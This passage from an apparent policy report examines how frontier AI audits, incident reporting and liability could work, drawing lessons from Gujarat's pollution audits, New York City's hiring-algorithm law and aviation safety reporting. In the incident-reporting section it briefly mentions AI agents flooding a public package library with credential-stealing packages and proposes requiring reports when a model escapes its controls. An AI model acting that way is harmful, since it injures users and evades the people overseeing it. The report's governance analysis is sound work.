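Reported pollution at plants under the new rules jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began at the start of the second year, although pollution there had been falling. The bonus therefore probably made reports more truthful, but something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors whose work had recently been rechecked also reported more accurately at plants under the old rules, perhaps because they realised that rechecks could happen there too.

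Duflo and her colleagues argue that the reforms depended on one another. If nobody rechecks the work, an auditor who is paid more can still invent the readings. If plants choose their auditors, auditors can still win business by being known for leniency. And an auditor assigned at random may skip measurements that the fee doesn't cover.

A simple calculation shows when this argument holds. An auditor has a financial reason to be honest if

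q × L > R + C,

where q is the chance that a recheck exposes a false report, L is what the auditor loses if caught, R is the future business that an honest report would cost, and C is the money saved by not doing the work. Suppose that q is 20 percent, L is $4 million, R is $1 million and C is $0.5 million.

| Rules | Gain from a false report | Expected loss if rechecked | Honest report pays? |
|---|---|---|---|
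| Company picks auditor, no rechecks | $1.5 million | $0 | No |
| Assigned auditor only | $0.5 million | $0 | No |
| Rechecks only | $1.5 million | $0.8 million | No |
| Both | $0.5 million | $0.8 million | Yes |

With these invented numbers, the two reforms have no effect unless both are adopted, so they are perfect complements. But if the auditor stood to lose $10 million, the expected loss would be $2 million and rechecks alone would be enough. Whether an AI regime needs to take the choice of auditor away from developers therefore depends partly on how likely a dishonest auditor is to get caught and how much it would then lose.

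### More inspections, little change

The same economists ran another experiment in Gujarat at about the same time, on inspections by the board's own staff. According to J-PAL, a research centre that runs randomized trials of public policies, the experiment covered 960 plants, and 481 of them received extra inspections. The researchers assigned these extra visits at random, so officials couldn't decide where to send the inspectors.

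*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports that compliance rose only slightly when the number of inspections more than doubled. Its working-paper version found that plants given extra inspections were more than twice as likely to be cited for breaking the rules, but the board was no more likely to find extreme polluters among them or to impose costly penalties.

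The researchers think the extra visits went to the wrong plants. When officials choose which plants to inspect, half get fewer than one inspection a year, while the plants they expect to be dirtiest may get ten. In simulations, Duflo and colleagues estimate that inspections chosen by officials cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. They also found that officials knew little about how much each plant polluted, so better monitoring would help officials too.

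In one experiment, assigning auditors at random stopped plants from shopping for a lenient one, but in the other, sending inspectors to random plants wasted visits on places with little to find. An AI regime could use both lessons by having a public body pick the auditor and letting the auditor decide where in the company to look hardest. An auditor who learns from an incident report or a whistleblower that something went wrong can target the audit much better.

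### New York City's hiring algorithms

Local Law 144 has required audits of hiring software in New York City since July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen applicants or candidates for promotion must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. In this report's terms, this is closer to an outside evaluation of the tool than to an audit of the employer.

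The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. If it selects 30 percent of men and 21 percent of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.7. Under a rule of thumb in federal employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so a tool can't fail its audit.

Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. A tool is covered only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use the same software in different ways, and only one would need an audit.

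In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) measured the law's results a few months after it took effect. They trained 155 students to search the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would, for up to 30 minutes each. The searches and a follow-up survey turned up 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers with openings in the city, 14 had published an audit. Most of the employers in the sample hire Cornell University graduates, so the figures may differ for other kinds of work.

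The 95 percent of employers without a published audit did not necessarily break the law. They might not use such a tool, or might have decided that their tool was not covered. Of the 26 employers that answered the survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't identify those that don't, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance."

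The published results also look suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, although auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many tools, perhaps most, would fall below that line. Several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Some lawyers may have advised employers not to publish, because a low ratio could help a federal agency or a rejected applicant sue, while the fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 a day for each violation. Wright and colleagues say that their data fit this explanation but can't prove it. If it is right, the threat of liability made the audits less useful to the public, because employers could choose which results to publish.

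Connecticut has taken a different approach in a law on hiring tools that takes effect in October 2027. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) explains that the law requires notices but no audits, and lets courts consider evidence of anti-bias testing in discrimination cases. That gives employers a reason to test and keep the results, though they might still show a court only the favorable ones.

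### Weak enforcement

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144, mostly by waiting for complaints. The New York State Comptroller reviewed the first two years of enforcement and concluded in December 2025 that the system was ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75 percent of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one test caller was told to complain to the employer.

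The department had also reviewed 32 companies that had published audits, and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, the data and how companies had posted the results. The department had not followed its own investigation workbook or consulted the city's technology office. Reviewing only these companies also could not identify employers that had published nothing.

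The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But it declined to study why so few people complained, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate the possible violations the Comptroller had found. The lack of evidence is not very reassuring, because most of the test complaints never reached the right office. A law can provide for independent auditors and fines and still achieve little if the office responsible for enforcing it doesn't look for companies that ignore it.

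### Assurance levels for frontier AI

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes private audits to verify frontier developers' claims and compare their practices with relevant standards. Auditors would examine the whole company, including the models it uses internally, its security and how its managers make safety decisions. The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

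| Level | What the auditor can establish | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, relying heavily on what the company provides | The best of current practice; a baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more confidential information and less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | More of the company's systems and processes, with fewer assumptions | Not yet feasible |
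| AAL-4 | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

An audit at the levels now available can't rule out serious deception by the company, so auditors also have to rely on other protections, such as whistleblowers and penalties for false statements. If audits at the higher AAL-4 level become possible, they could partly replace these protections.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have access to the inside of models, training processes, governance records and staff. To protect secrets, a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on site under strict confidentiality terms. Auditors should choose their own measures and criteria, because a company could otherwise pick a test it will pass.

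To limit conflicts of interest, the proposal also calls for disclosure of financial relationships, standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and a waiting period before people move between auditors and developers. It recommends accrediting auditors and creating an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the US board that oversees the accountants of public companies. (Members of Congress also disagree about whether evaluators should need a licence.) The proposal is less definite about how auditors should be paid, which is the arrangement that the Gujarat experiment changed most directly. It calls for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

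An accurate audit can also go out of date within days or weeks when a developer changes its model or software. In the pathogen case, the filters were off for three weeks. An auditor who tested the product on one random day that year would have had about a 6 percent chance (21 days out of 365) of catching the lapse. An auditor with complete logs could have found the lapse months later. Brundage and colleagues recommend automated monitoring, extra reviews after major releases or incidents, and findings that expire when their assumptions no longer hold.

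*Frontier AI Auditing* argues from experience in other industries and does not test its proposals on AI companies. Some of its authors work at organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, which evaluate frontier models and might get more work if audits became common. This is the kind of interest they ask auditors to disclose, though it doesn't make their recommendations wrong.

### What evaluation reports leave out

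Readers of today's evaluation reports often can't judge how independent the evaluators were. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 reports on advanced models from 2023 to 2025. It scored each report's coverage of a subject as 0 (absent), 1 (minimal) or 2 (comprehensive). The scores measure what the reports disclosed, not the quality of the tests.

| Subject | Average score, out of 2 |
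|---|---|
| What the evaluators tested | 1.25 |
| How they tested it | 1.15 |
| Who the evaluators were | 0.75 |
| Assumptions behind the tests | 0.56 |
| Access and resources | 0.35 |
| How evaluators were selected and paid | 0.15 |

Seventeen of the 20 reports had nothing on how the evaluators were selected or paid, including all seven by outside bodies (METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute). The omission doesn't show that anyone had a conflict of interest, and it matters less for a government institute, which does not depend on developers for its income. But if a report finds no danger, its readers need to know whether the evaluators had enough access to find one and whether they could have reported it without risking their income.

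Staufer and colleagues propose an "audit card", a standard set of disclosures to go with each report. It would cover the evaluators' background, access, selection and pay, the scope and methods of the tests, and any independent review. The card would cost little compared with the tests and would make a weak audit easier to recognise, but it would not give the auditor better access or a stronger reason to be honest.

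### How the Illinois audit compares

The table compares the Illinois audit duty with the older regimes.

| Need | Gujarat, old rules | Gujarat, new rules | New York City | Illinois, from 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Legal pollution limits | Same | No minimum result | The developer's own framework |
| Access | Three visits a year | Same | Often none to the vendor's model or data | All materials reasonably necessary |
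| Who picks the auditor | The plant | Chance | The employer | The developer |
| Who pays | The plant | A central fund | The employer | The developer |
| If the result is bad | Fines, closure or loss of utilities, mostly for extreme cases | Same | No penalty under the audit law | Publication; no power to block the model |

The Illinois law is strongest on access. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, explains that a developer must give the auditor everything the auditor reasonably needs, though the developer can set security and confidentiality rules. In New York City, by contrast, an auditor often can't examine the software at all, because the employer rents it from another company. Illinois has also avoided most of the problem of null compliance, because whether a developer is covered depends on computation and revenue, which are much harder to dispute than how heavily a manager weighs a score.

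The standard is weaker, since a developer can pass by promising little in its framework. The report must also contain recommendations (DLA Piper, 2026), so an auditor can at least point out a gap in the framework. Crowell & Moring report that the law requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have such standards, but standards for auditing AI are only beginning to appear. Bramwell's *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026) argues that the profession itself doesn't exist yet. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that the 2028 start gives developers time to prepare, and it gives auditors the same time.

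Illinois has done less to make auditors independent of the companies they audit. The law has rules on financial interests and fees, but the developer still chooses its auditor and can replace it the next year. Gujarat's old audit system also had independence rules, and they failed while plants chose their auditors. The problem could be worse in AI because there are so few large developers. An audit firm with five equal clients would lose a fifth of its income if one of them left.

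A small market also has an advantage, since one exposed lie could ruin an audit firm's reputation with every client. Duflo and colleagues expect reputation to work better when there are few auditors, but they add that American experience shows reputation isn't enough without oversight. They also suggest assigning auditors for several years when a client's business takes a long time to learn. This would suit frontier AI, where a new auditor might spend months learning how a company trains and tests its models.

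### Can an audit work without sanctions?

A bad audit result could put pressure on a company even if no authority punishes it. Investors could sell their shares, insurers could raise their prices, customers could choose another developer, and managers could fix a problem to avoid embarrassment. Brundage and colleagues rely partly on this kind of pressure. They want governments to require audits of the AI systems they buy, and to settle which AI risks insurers may exclude from their policies. A law could also reward companies for passing an audit, for example by shielding certified companies from some lawsuits.

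The older regimes offer some support for the idea. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it uses automated hiring tools elsewhere but, without having been fined, has stopped using them for jobs in New York City because of Local Law 144. In Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more, so at least some plants seem to have valued an honest report.

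But public pressure mostly failed in New York. Students who couldn't find an audit report clicked through an average of 19 pages before giving up. None of the published reports explained enough to help an applicant decide whether to apply. Fear of publicity may even have done harm, since it gave employers a reason to withhold bad results. Frontier AI is more promising, because governments and large companies buy these models and can pay experts to read the audits. There are also few enough developers for journalists to notice if one fails to publish the summary Illinois requires.

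In the Gujarat experiment, plants that exceeded the limits moderately faced few serious penalties, and more truthful reports hardly changed how much they polluted. This suggests that truthful reports alone weren't enough to make them clean up. But the auditors sent their reports only to the plant and the board, so customers, lenders and neighbours had little chance to react. We can therefore learn little from the experiment about what publishing the reports would have achieved.

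Private pressure also depends on who would suffer from the problem. A bank that buys an AI model has good reason to care whether the model leaks data or makes mistakes, and an audit that reveals either could lose the developer a sale. The bank has much less reason to care whether the model could help a stranger make a pathogen, especially if a safer model costs more. Similarly, investors and insurers will charge a careless developer more for a risk to the public only if they expect the developer to have to pay for the harm.

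## What does incident reporting need in order to work?

In the pathogen case, a prompt incident report could have led other developers to check their filters months before the auditor found the lapse. But a report helps only if someone notices the problem, passes it on and gets a response.

The aviation industry learned from a crash that incident reports need to reach other airlines. On December 1, 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early on the way to Dulles Airport in Virginia and hit a mountain. All 92 people on board died. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that another airline's crew had made the same mistake there six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

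### From an incident to a change in practice

Five steps lead from an incident to a change, and each relies on a different part of the regime.

| Step | What can go wrong | What the step relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Someone notices the incident | Nobody checks the logs | Monitoring, evaluations and audits |
| Someone is willing to report it | The report could bring a fine, a lawsuit or dismissal | Limits on liability, whistleblower protection, penalties for silence |
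| The rules count it as reportable | The definition covers only physical harm | A legal definition that companies and officials share |
| Someone analyses the reports | Nobody reads or compares them | Expert staff, for example at a government institute that runs evaluations |
| Someone acts on the findings | The office can only file the report | A regulator's powers, or developers' own safety frameworks |

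The success rates of the steps multiply, as they do for if-then commitments. If each of the five steps works 80 percent of the time, only about 33 percent of incidents lead to a change. Perfecting one step raises this to 41 percent. If any step is missing, no incident leads to a change unless the news gets out another way, such as through a journalist.

### Why American pilots report to NASA

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) collects voluntary reports of mistakes and hazards from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, first tried to collect the reports itself in 1975. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) explains that most aviation organisations opposed the programme. Their members had helped the FAA with an earlier study of near collisions and believed the agency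 had manipulated or left out their data. They were also reluctant to confess mistakes to an agency that could punish them.

The FAA therefore asked NASA to receive and analyse the reports. NASA had experts on human error and no power to penalise pilots. Its version of the system opened in April 1976, and the FAA paid for it.

The reporter's name is on a strip attached to the form. NASA may phone the reporter for details before it sends the strip back and deletes anything else that could identify the people involved. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), NASA has never breached this confidentiality, and the FAA may not use the reports to punish anyone.

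The FAA may still learn of a violation from another source, such as a controller who saw it. In that case, a pilot who has filed a report avoids a fine or suspension if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
- The pilot sent the report within 10 days of the violation or of becoming aware of it.

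The FAA can still put the violation on record. Reports of crimes and accidents get no protection, and NASA forwards them to the authorities with the names included.

ASRS is only one of aviation's sources of information. Other rules make some reports compulsory, and the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents. European law also combines compulsory and voluntary reporting. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) cites that law as evidence that reports can be required without punishing the people who make them. *Beyond Training* (2026) stresses the separation between airlines, regulators and investigators, because without it airlines tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them.

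### What the reports led to

In its first quarter, ASRS received 1,464 reports and sent out 130 alerts about possible hazards. Billings, a NASA researcher, recorded 108 responses from the FAA and others, with action under way on 70. ASRS now receives more than 10,000 reports in a typical month and has received over 2.3 million in total. It has issued about 8,150 alerts, or one for every 280 reports. Reports that don't lead to alerts can still be useful, because researchers search them for patterns and NASA publishes excerpts in a newsletter. NASA also says ASRS played a considerable part in the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars crews from non-essential activities at critical stages of a flight.

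This is NASA's account of its own programme, and NASA accepts that nobody can know how many accidents the reports prevented. In 1979 the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, said his regional directors had learned nothing significant from ASRS that they didn't already know. Aviation groups disagreed and pointed to specific improvements, such as the resurfacing of a runway that had been dangerously slick when wet.

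The number of reports is a poor measure of danger. AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’* reported that NASA took ASRS's record year in 2023 as a sign of a healthy safety culture. A fall in reports can also hide a growing problem. Moore (1987), in *Aviation Safety*, describes how the FAA used its own, separate database of near collisions after the government fired most air traffic controllers during a strike in 1981. The FAA repeatedly cited a fall in these reports as a sign that flying was as safe as before.

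A consumer group then obtained the original reports and found that many had never reached the database. The FAA raised its count of near collisions from 286 to 475 for 1983 and from 299 to 589 for 1984. Pilots had reported the near collisions, but the agency that was supposed to analyse the reports had lost track of many. It also had an interest in a low count, which is another reason to give the analysis to someone else.

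### When protection for reporters changes

From 1968 to 1971, the FAA did not punish airlines for near collisions they reported, and it received an average of 1,620 reports a year. The protection expired in 1972, and the number fell to 231. McKenzie and Shughart's *Deregulation and Air Travel Safety*, which gives these figures, warns that the counts are highly sensitive to how the FAA collects them and to attention from the media and Congress. Still, a fall of 86 percent is hard to explain unless the protection played a large part.

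ASRS later narrowed its protection, and reporting did not collapse. At first, one report shielded everyone involved in an incident from FAA penalties. Bond wanted to end this immunity while keeping the reports confidential. He said that in 1976 and 1977 the FAA completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots, while immunity blocked another 116. One airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file one whenever they might have come close to a violation. Bond considered this practice an abuse, though it probably also produced more reports.

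A congressman who examined the blocked cases found that about 28 percent had failed because the FAA missed a 45-day deadline for asking NASA whether a report existed. Under the compromise reached in 1979, only the person who files a report gets protection, and the FAA can finish its investigation. ASRS received more than 5,000 reports a year before the change. In 2023 it received 106,087, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. This shows that a reporting system can attract many reports without protecting everyone involved. It doesn't show that narrower immunity is better, because air traffic has also grown enormously since 1979.

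The design of the programme matters too. Between 2001 and 2011, air traffic controllers never sent more than 1,689 reports a year directly to ASRS. In 2010 they sent 8,474 through a newer programme of their own, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. That programme's separate enforcement policy may help explain the difference, but controllers may also have found the programme easier to use or felt more encouraged to report.

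### Reporting and liability

A report can become evidence against the person or company that files it. Lawmakers can respond by keeping reports confidential, by giving reporters limited immunity, or by punishing silence. A simple model shows how these remedies interact. A company has a financial reason to report if

(1 − s) × D < q × (D + F),

where D is what the company would pay in penalties and damages once the incident is known, s is the share of this that the law waives for companies that report, q is the chance that a hidden incident comes out anyway, and F is the fine for hiding it. Suppose that D is $10 million and F is $1 million, the most that California can fine a developer for one violation of SB 53.

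| Share waived for reporting | Chance that a hidden incident comes out | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of silence | Does reporting pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | $10 million | $1.1 million | No |
| Half | 10% | $5 million | $1.1 million | No |
| None | 60% | $10 million | $6.6 million | No |
| Half | 60% | $5 million | $6.6 million | Yes |

In this example, limited immunity works only if audits, whistleblowers or journalists are likely to uncover what the company hides. Without them or any immunity, the fine for not reporting would have to exceed $90 million, so such a fine depends heavily on other parts of the regime. Waiving nearly all the costs would also work, but it would remove much of the threat that liability is supposed to create. The FAA limits this problem by excluding deliberate violations and accidents from its waiver and by waiving only its own penalties, so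 injured passengers can still sue.

Confidentiality is harder to arrange in AI than in aviation. A report from one of many thousands of pilots is easy to make anonymous, but only a few companies build frontier models, so an unusual incident could identify the company. *Beyond Predictable Paths* recommends categories broad enough that each contains enough reports. With so few developers, such categories might leave out the details that others need to fix the same fault.

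Aviation also protects individuals who report, while AI laws mostly require companies to report. In the pathogen case, a promise not to fine the company might have persuaded the manager to report the missing filters. The engineer he told to keep quiet would have needed whistleblower protection instead.

### One definition in Europe

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report a "serious incident" to the AI Office. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* argues that the whole duty depends on how this term is defined, and that lawmakers wrote the definition for finished AI products before they added the rules on models. The definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or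 the environment.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 fits this definition badly. It caused no physical damage, and "property" here seems to mean physical objects. The European Commission's guidelines and the Code of Practice also count serious cybersecurity breaches, but neither binds a court. The main model in the attack was an internal one, which the Act may not cover by itself. A second model, which OpenAI released to the public during the incident, was a clearer reason to report.

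OpenAI reported the attack to the AI Office, but not an incident two months earlier. In that incident, its agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords and other credentials. The Institute for Law & AI thinks legal uncertainty may be part of the reason OpenAI didn't report it. The institute wants the AI Office to clarify the definition and to treat developers that report all their incidents as acting in good faith. This would be a milder version of aviation's immunity. The Code already states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

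### California's reporting channel

California developers send their reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Besides the narrow definition of a reportable incident, the Institute for Law & AI identifies weaknesses in how incidents are reported and handled afterward. A report need only include the date, the reason the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use of a model, and a "short and plain" description. Under SB 53, the office cannot require a technical investigation or a follow-up report. It can share reports with parts of the state and federal governments, but not with other developers whose models may have the same fault. Before the TWA crash, a warning from another airline's pilots similarly did not reach TWA's pilots.

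Under SB 53, the public receives only a yearly summary of the combined reports, starting in January 2027. A low number in the first summary would be weak evidence of safety, since even the attack on Hugging Face did not qualify for reporting.

The Institute for Law & AI proposes requiring developers to report events such as a model escaping its controls or carrying out a cyberattack, even if no one is hurt. Developers would also have to report near misses, and to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents so that they couldn't avoid reporting by not looking. The office could compel records and testimony and send confidential warnings to other developers. These proposals would strengthen every step in the table except willingness to report, since they don't include immunity.

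### Twenty jurisdictions

Few other governments have a working channel for incident reports. In an August 2026 study of twenty jurisdictions, Schwab and colleagues looked for four elements of a reporting duty: a body to report to, a triggering event, a deadline, and a consequence for failing to report. They found 27 provisions that require or recommend reporting, 19 of which state no consequence. Only three state both a fixed deadline and a consequence. Two are in EU law, and the third covers the use of generative AI in Brazil's courts.

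Eight jurisdictions have no duty to report serious incidents caused by general-purpose AI: Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates. Canada has an institute that evaluates AI models, and the Emirates have a financial supervisor that could receive reports, so a country can have capable staff who lack the information they need. Eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds.

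Schwab and colleagues apply a strict test. They treat a duty to report "without undue delay" as incomplete because it has no fixed deadline, although a court could surely find a year's delay undue. But a more lenient test would not change their finding that, among the twenty jurisdictions, only EU law has a binding duty in force for AI providers to report serious incidents.

Some governments use reporting channels built for other purposes. South Korea has a binding AI law with no reporting channel, so AI incidents can be reported only under voluntary guidelines for financial companies. Borrowed channels come with an experienced regulator, but they still cover only the events they were designed for. An AI incident that causes no data breach, service outage or suspicious payment may not have to be reported.

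No jurisdiction in the study has a body that combines reports from different developers. If three companies each saw a minor version of the same failure, nobody would have the job of noticing the pattern. Mature financial regimes, by contrast, require each firm to group its own incidents to look for common causes.

### What 480 public incidents can show

Without good official records, researchers rely on public collections of news reports. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, studied 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database. Companies' monitoring had detected only 24 of them, or 5 percent. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and lawsuits revealed the other 456.

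Companies may detect more than 5 percent of their incidents, because a problem that a company finds and fixes quietly rarely enters a public database, as Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge. If companies had privately caught another 1,000 incidents of the same kind, they would have detected 69 percent of the total.

The study also treats missing evidence inconsistently. Mumtaz and colleagues used automated searches of the incident records to judge whether companies had met nine legal or voluntary standards. They say they keep "insufficient evidence" separate from non-compliance. Yet they count 77.1 percent of the incidents as non-compliant with the EU AI Act's monitoring rule because the records contain no evidence of monitoring. For European data protection law, they put 92.2 percent of the relevant cases under "insufficient evidence". That is the sounder approach, because a news story about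 a faulty chatbot is unlikely to describe the company's monitoring. In addition, the sample begins four years before the EU adopted the Act.

The study rates 87.5 percent of the internally detected incidents as at least partly compliant with the monitoring rule, against 5.3 percent of the others. This comparison is partly circular, because the researchers counted how an incident was detected as one of the signs of monitoring. The figures show how much outsiders contribute to what the public knows, but they can't show how often companies monitor their systems or whether more monitoring would prevent harm.

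*From Incidents to Insights* (2025) points out that AI incident databases also lack the investigators that aviation has. A public database can record that a system failed, but usually can't establish why.

### What evaluations and audits get back

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes how reports could improve the other parts of a safety regime. Experts could design new evaluations for a danger that a report reveals, and developers could update their safety frameworks, audit procedures and customer checks. Kolt and colleagues propose sharing reports on risks only with developers that contribute their own. This would give companies a reason to report even without a penalty for staying silent, but a developer that didn't take part would miss the warnings and its users would remain exposed.

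In the pathogen case, evaluators at other companies would learn from a shared report that they should test what business customers can do with their models, not only the standard product. Auditors would learn to ask for a record of every change to the filters. Without the report, the evaluations and audits would continue, but the other companies might repeat the first company's mistake.

Incident reports can also show how often evaluations miss dangerous abilities. Suppose evaluators clear 50 models, and four later cause serious incidents through abilities the tests should have found. The tests missed at least four dangerous models, and possibly more, since some incidents go unreported. Without reports of those four incidents, the tests would seem to have a perfect record. Legislators need the same information to judge whether their rules work, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*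 (2025) calls a reporting system a critical first step towards measuring the benefits and costs of regulation.

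## Can a duty of care replace the other components?

A duty of care leaves developers to decide how to avoid causing harm. If they expected to pay for all the harm they caused, they would have a financial reason to test their models and hire auditors even if no law required it. Liability could then achieve much of what the other components are meant to achieve.

### How negligence works

Under US tort law, which lets people sue over injuries, everyone already has a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that this duty covers frontier developers too. A victim who sues has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm.

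In the pathogen case, a detailed rule might require filters for every customer. An inspector could check for them before anyone fell ill, and the company would know exactly what to do. But the rule wouldn't help against a danger its drafters hadn't thought of, such as a customer retraining the model. A duty of care covers both situations, though the company has to judge what a court would later consider reasonable.

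Shavell (2008), in *liability for accidents*, gives the economic version of reasonable care. Let x be spending on care, p(x) the chance of an accident, which falls as x rises, and h the harm. The best level of care minimises the total cost,

x + p(x)h.

Suppose a $2 million safeguard cuts the chance of a $1 billion accident from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. It prevents $5 million in expected harm, so leaving it out would be negligent by this test. American courts have sometimes reasoned similarly. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 case about a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Most tugboats had none, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care because a receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo. A developer therefore can't escape liability just by showing that its rivals leave out the same safeguard.

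Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful, so the court doesn't have to work out how much care was reasonable. Strict liability also gives a company a reason to limit a risky activity, whereas a company that is liable only for negligence can release many risky models and pay nothing as long as it takes due care with each. Courts mostly reserve strict liability for unusually dangerous activities, such as using explosives, and van der Merwe and colleagues say courts are reluctant to add other activities.

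### Four factors

Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, which a law journal published in 1984, identifies four factors that determine whether liability or regulation is the better way to control a risk:

- whether companies or regulators know more about the risk
- whether a company could pay for the harm
- whether anyone would sue
- how much each system costs to run

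Developers know more than officials about their models, which favours liability. But officials may know more about some of the dangers outside the company. A government laboratory may know how hard a pathogen is to grow, and an incident office could learn of similar failures at several developers. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) shows that regulation can be better than liability when officials know of a danger that companies underestimate.

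A developer's limited ability to pay is a reason for regulation, because a catastrophe could cost far more than the developer owns. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the developer has $50 billion, and the victims have an even chance of winning in court. The developer's expected payment is then $25 billion, a fortieth of the harm. Suppose also that a safeguard costing $100 million a year would cut the yearly chance of the catastrophe from 0.2 to 0.1 percent. It would save society an expected $1 billion a year, but would save the developer only $25 million. The managers might still buy the safeguard out of concern for the public or the company's reputation, but liability alone wouldn't give them enough reason to.

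Victims also can't sue if they don't know who harmed them. Someone whose bank password is stolen may never learn that the thief used AI, let alone which company's model. In the pathogen case, the families would need records connecting the customer to the model, which the developer might not have if the customer ran a downloaded model on a private computer. Courts can partly make up for missed cases by awarding higher damages. If victims win compensation only half the time, doubling the damages restores the company's incentive to be careful, but not if the company couldn't pay even the original amount.

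Liability is often cheaper to run than regulation, because courts examine a company's conduct only after harm, while regulators also have to check companies that never cause any (Shavell 2012, *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*). But estimates suggest that lawsuits incur a dollar or more in legal and other costs for every dollar a victim receives. The cost of regulation matters less for frontier AI, since there are only a few large developers to supervise and a catastrophe would cost far more than supervising them.

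These factors favour regulation for AI catastrophes and make liability more promising for smaller harms that victims can trace. Shavell lists nuclear accidents and the mass use of drugs with harmful side effects among the risks for which liability alone may be seriously inadequate.

### Why Shavell favours using both

In Shavell's model, companies differ in how much harm they could cause, but the regulator can't tell them apart and must set one minimum level of care for all. The most dangerous companies then take too little care and the least dangerous take too much. If companies are also liable, the more dangerous ones have a reason to exceed the minimum, so the regulator can set it lower.

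Shavell illustrates this with parties that would each cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm in an accident. With regulation alone, the best rule requires each party to spend $86.12 on care. The table shows how the best rule changes when the parties are also liable.

| Each party's assets | Chance of a lawsuit after harm | Best required spending | Who spends more because of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
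| $80,000 | 90% | $70 | Parties that would cause less than about $13,000 of harm |
| $70,000 | 65% | $76 | Parties that would cause less than about $31,000 of harm |
| $60,000 | 50% | $86.12 | Everyone |

In the last row, liability is so weak that it adds nothing to the rule. An AI catastrophe would probably resemble that case, while a cyberattack that cost a few million dollars and left clear evidence might be closer to the case in the first row.

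Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, the published version of this work, calls joint use of liability and regulation "generally socially advantageous". In the example, having both is often worthwhile even though they are close substitutes, not complements in the sense used here. A party that takes no care is certain to have an accident, so the average cost with neither instrument is $55,000. Either instrument alone brings the average cost, including spending on care, below $100, and adding the other saves a few dollars at most.

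### The case for relying on liability

In Shavell's model, liability alone is best if companies understand the risks, victims always sue and every company can pay in full. The best regulatory minimum is then zero, so a legislature would not need to require audits. Suppose an audit costs $10 million. A developer would buy it without being told to if it cut expected damages by $15 million. If it cut them by only $2 million, a law requiring the audit would waste $8 million. The developer could also direct the auditor to the safeguards it knew were weakest.

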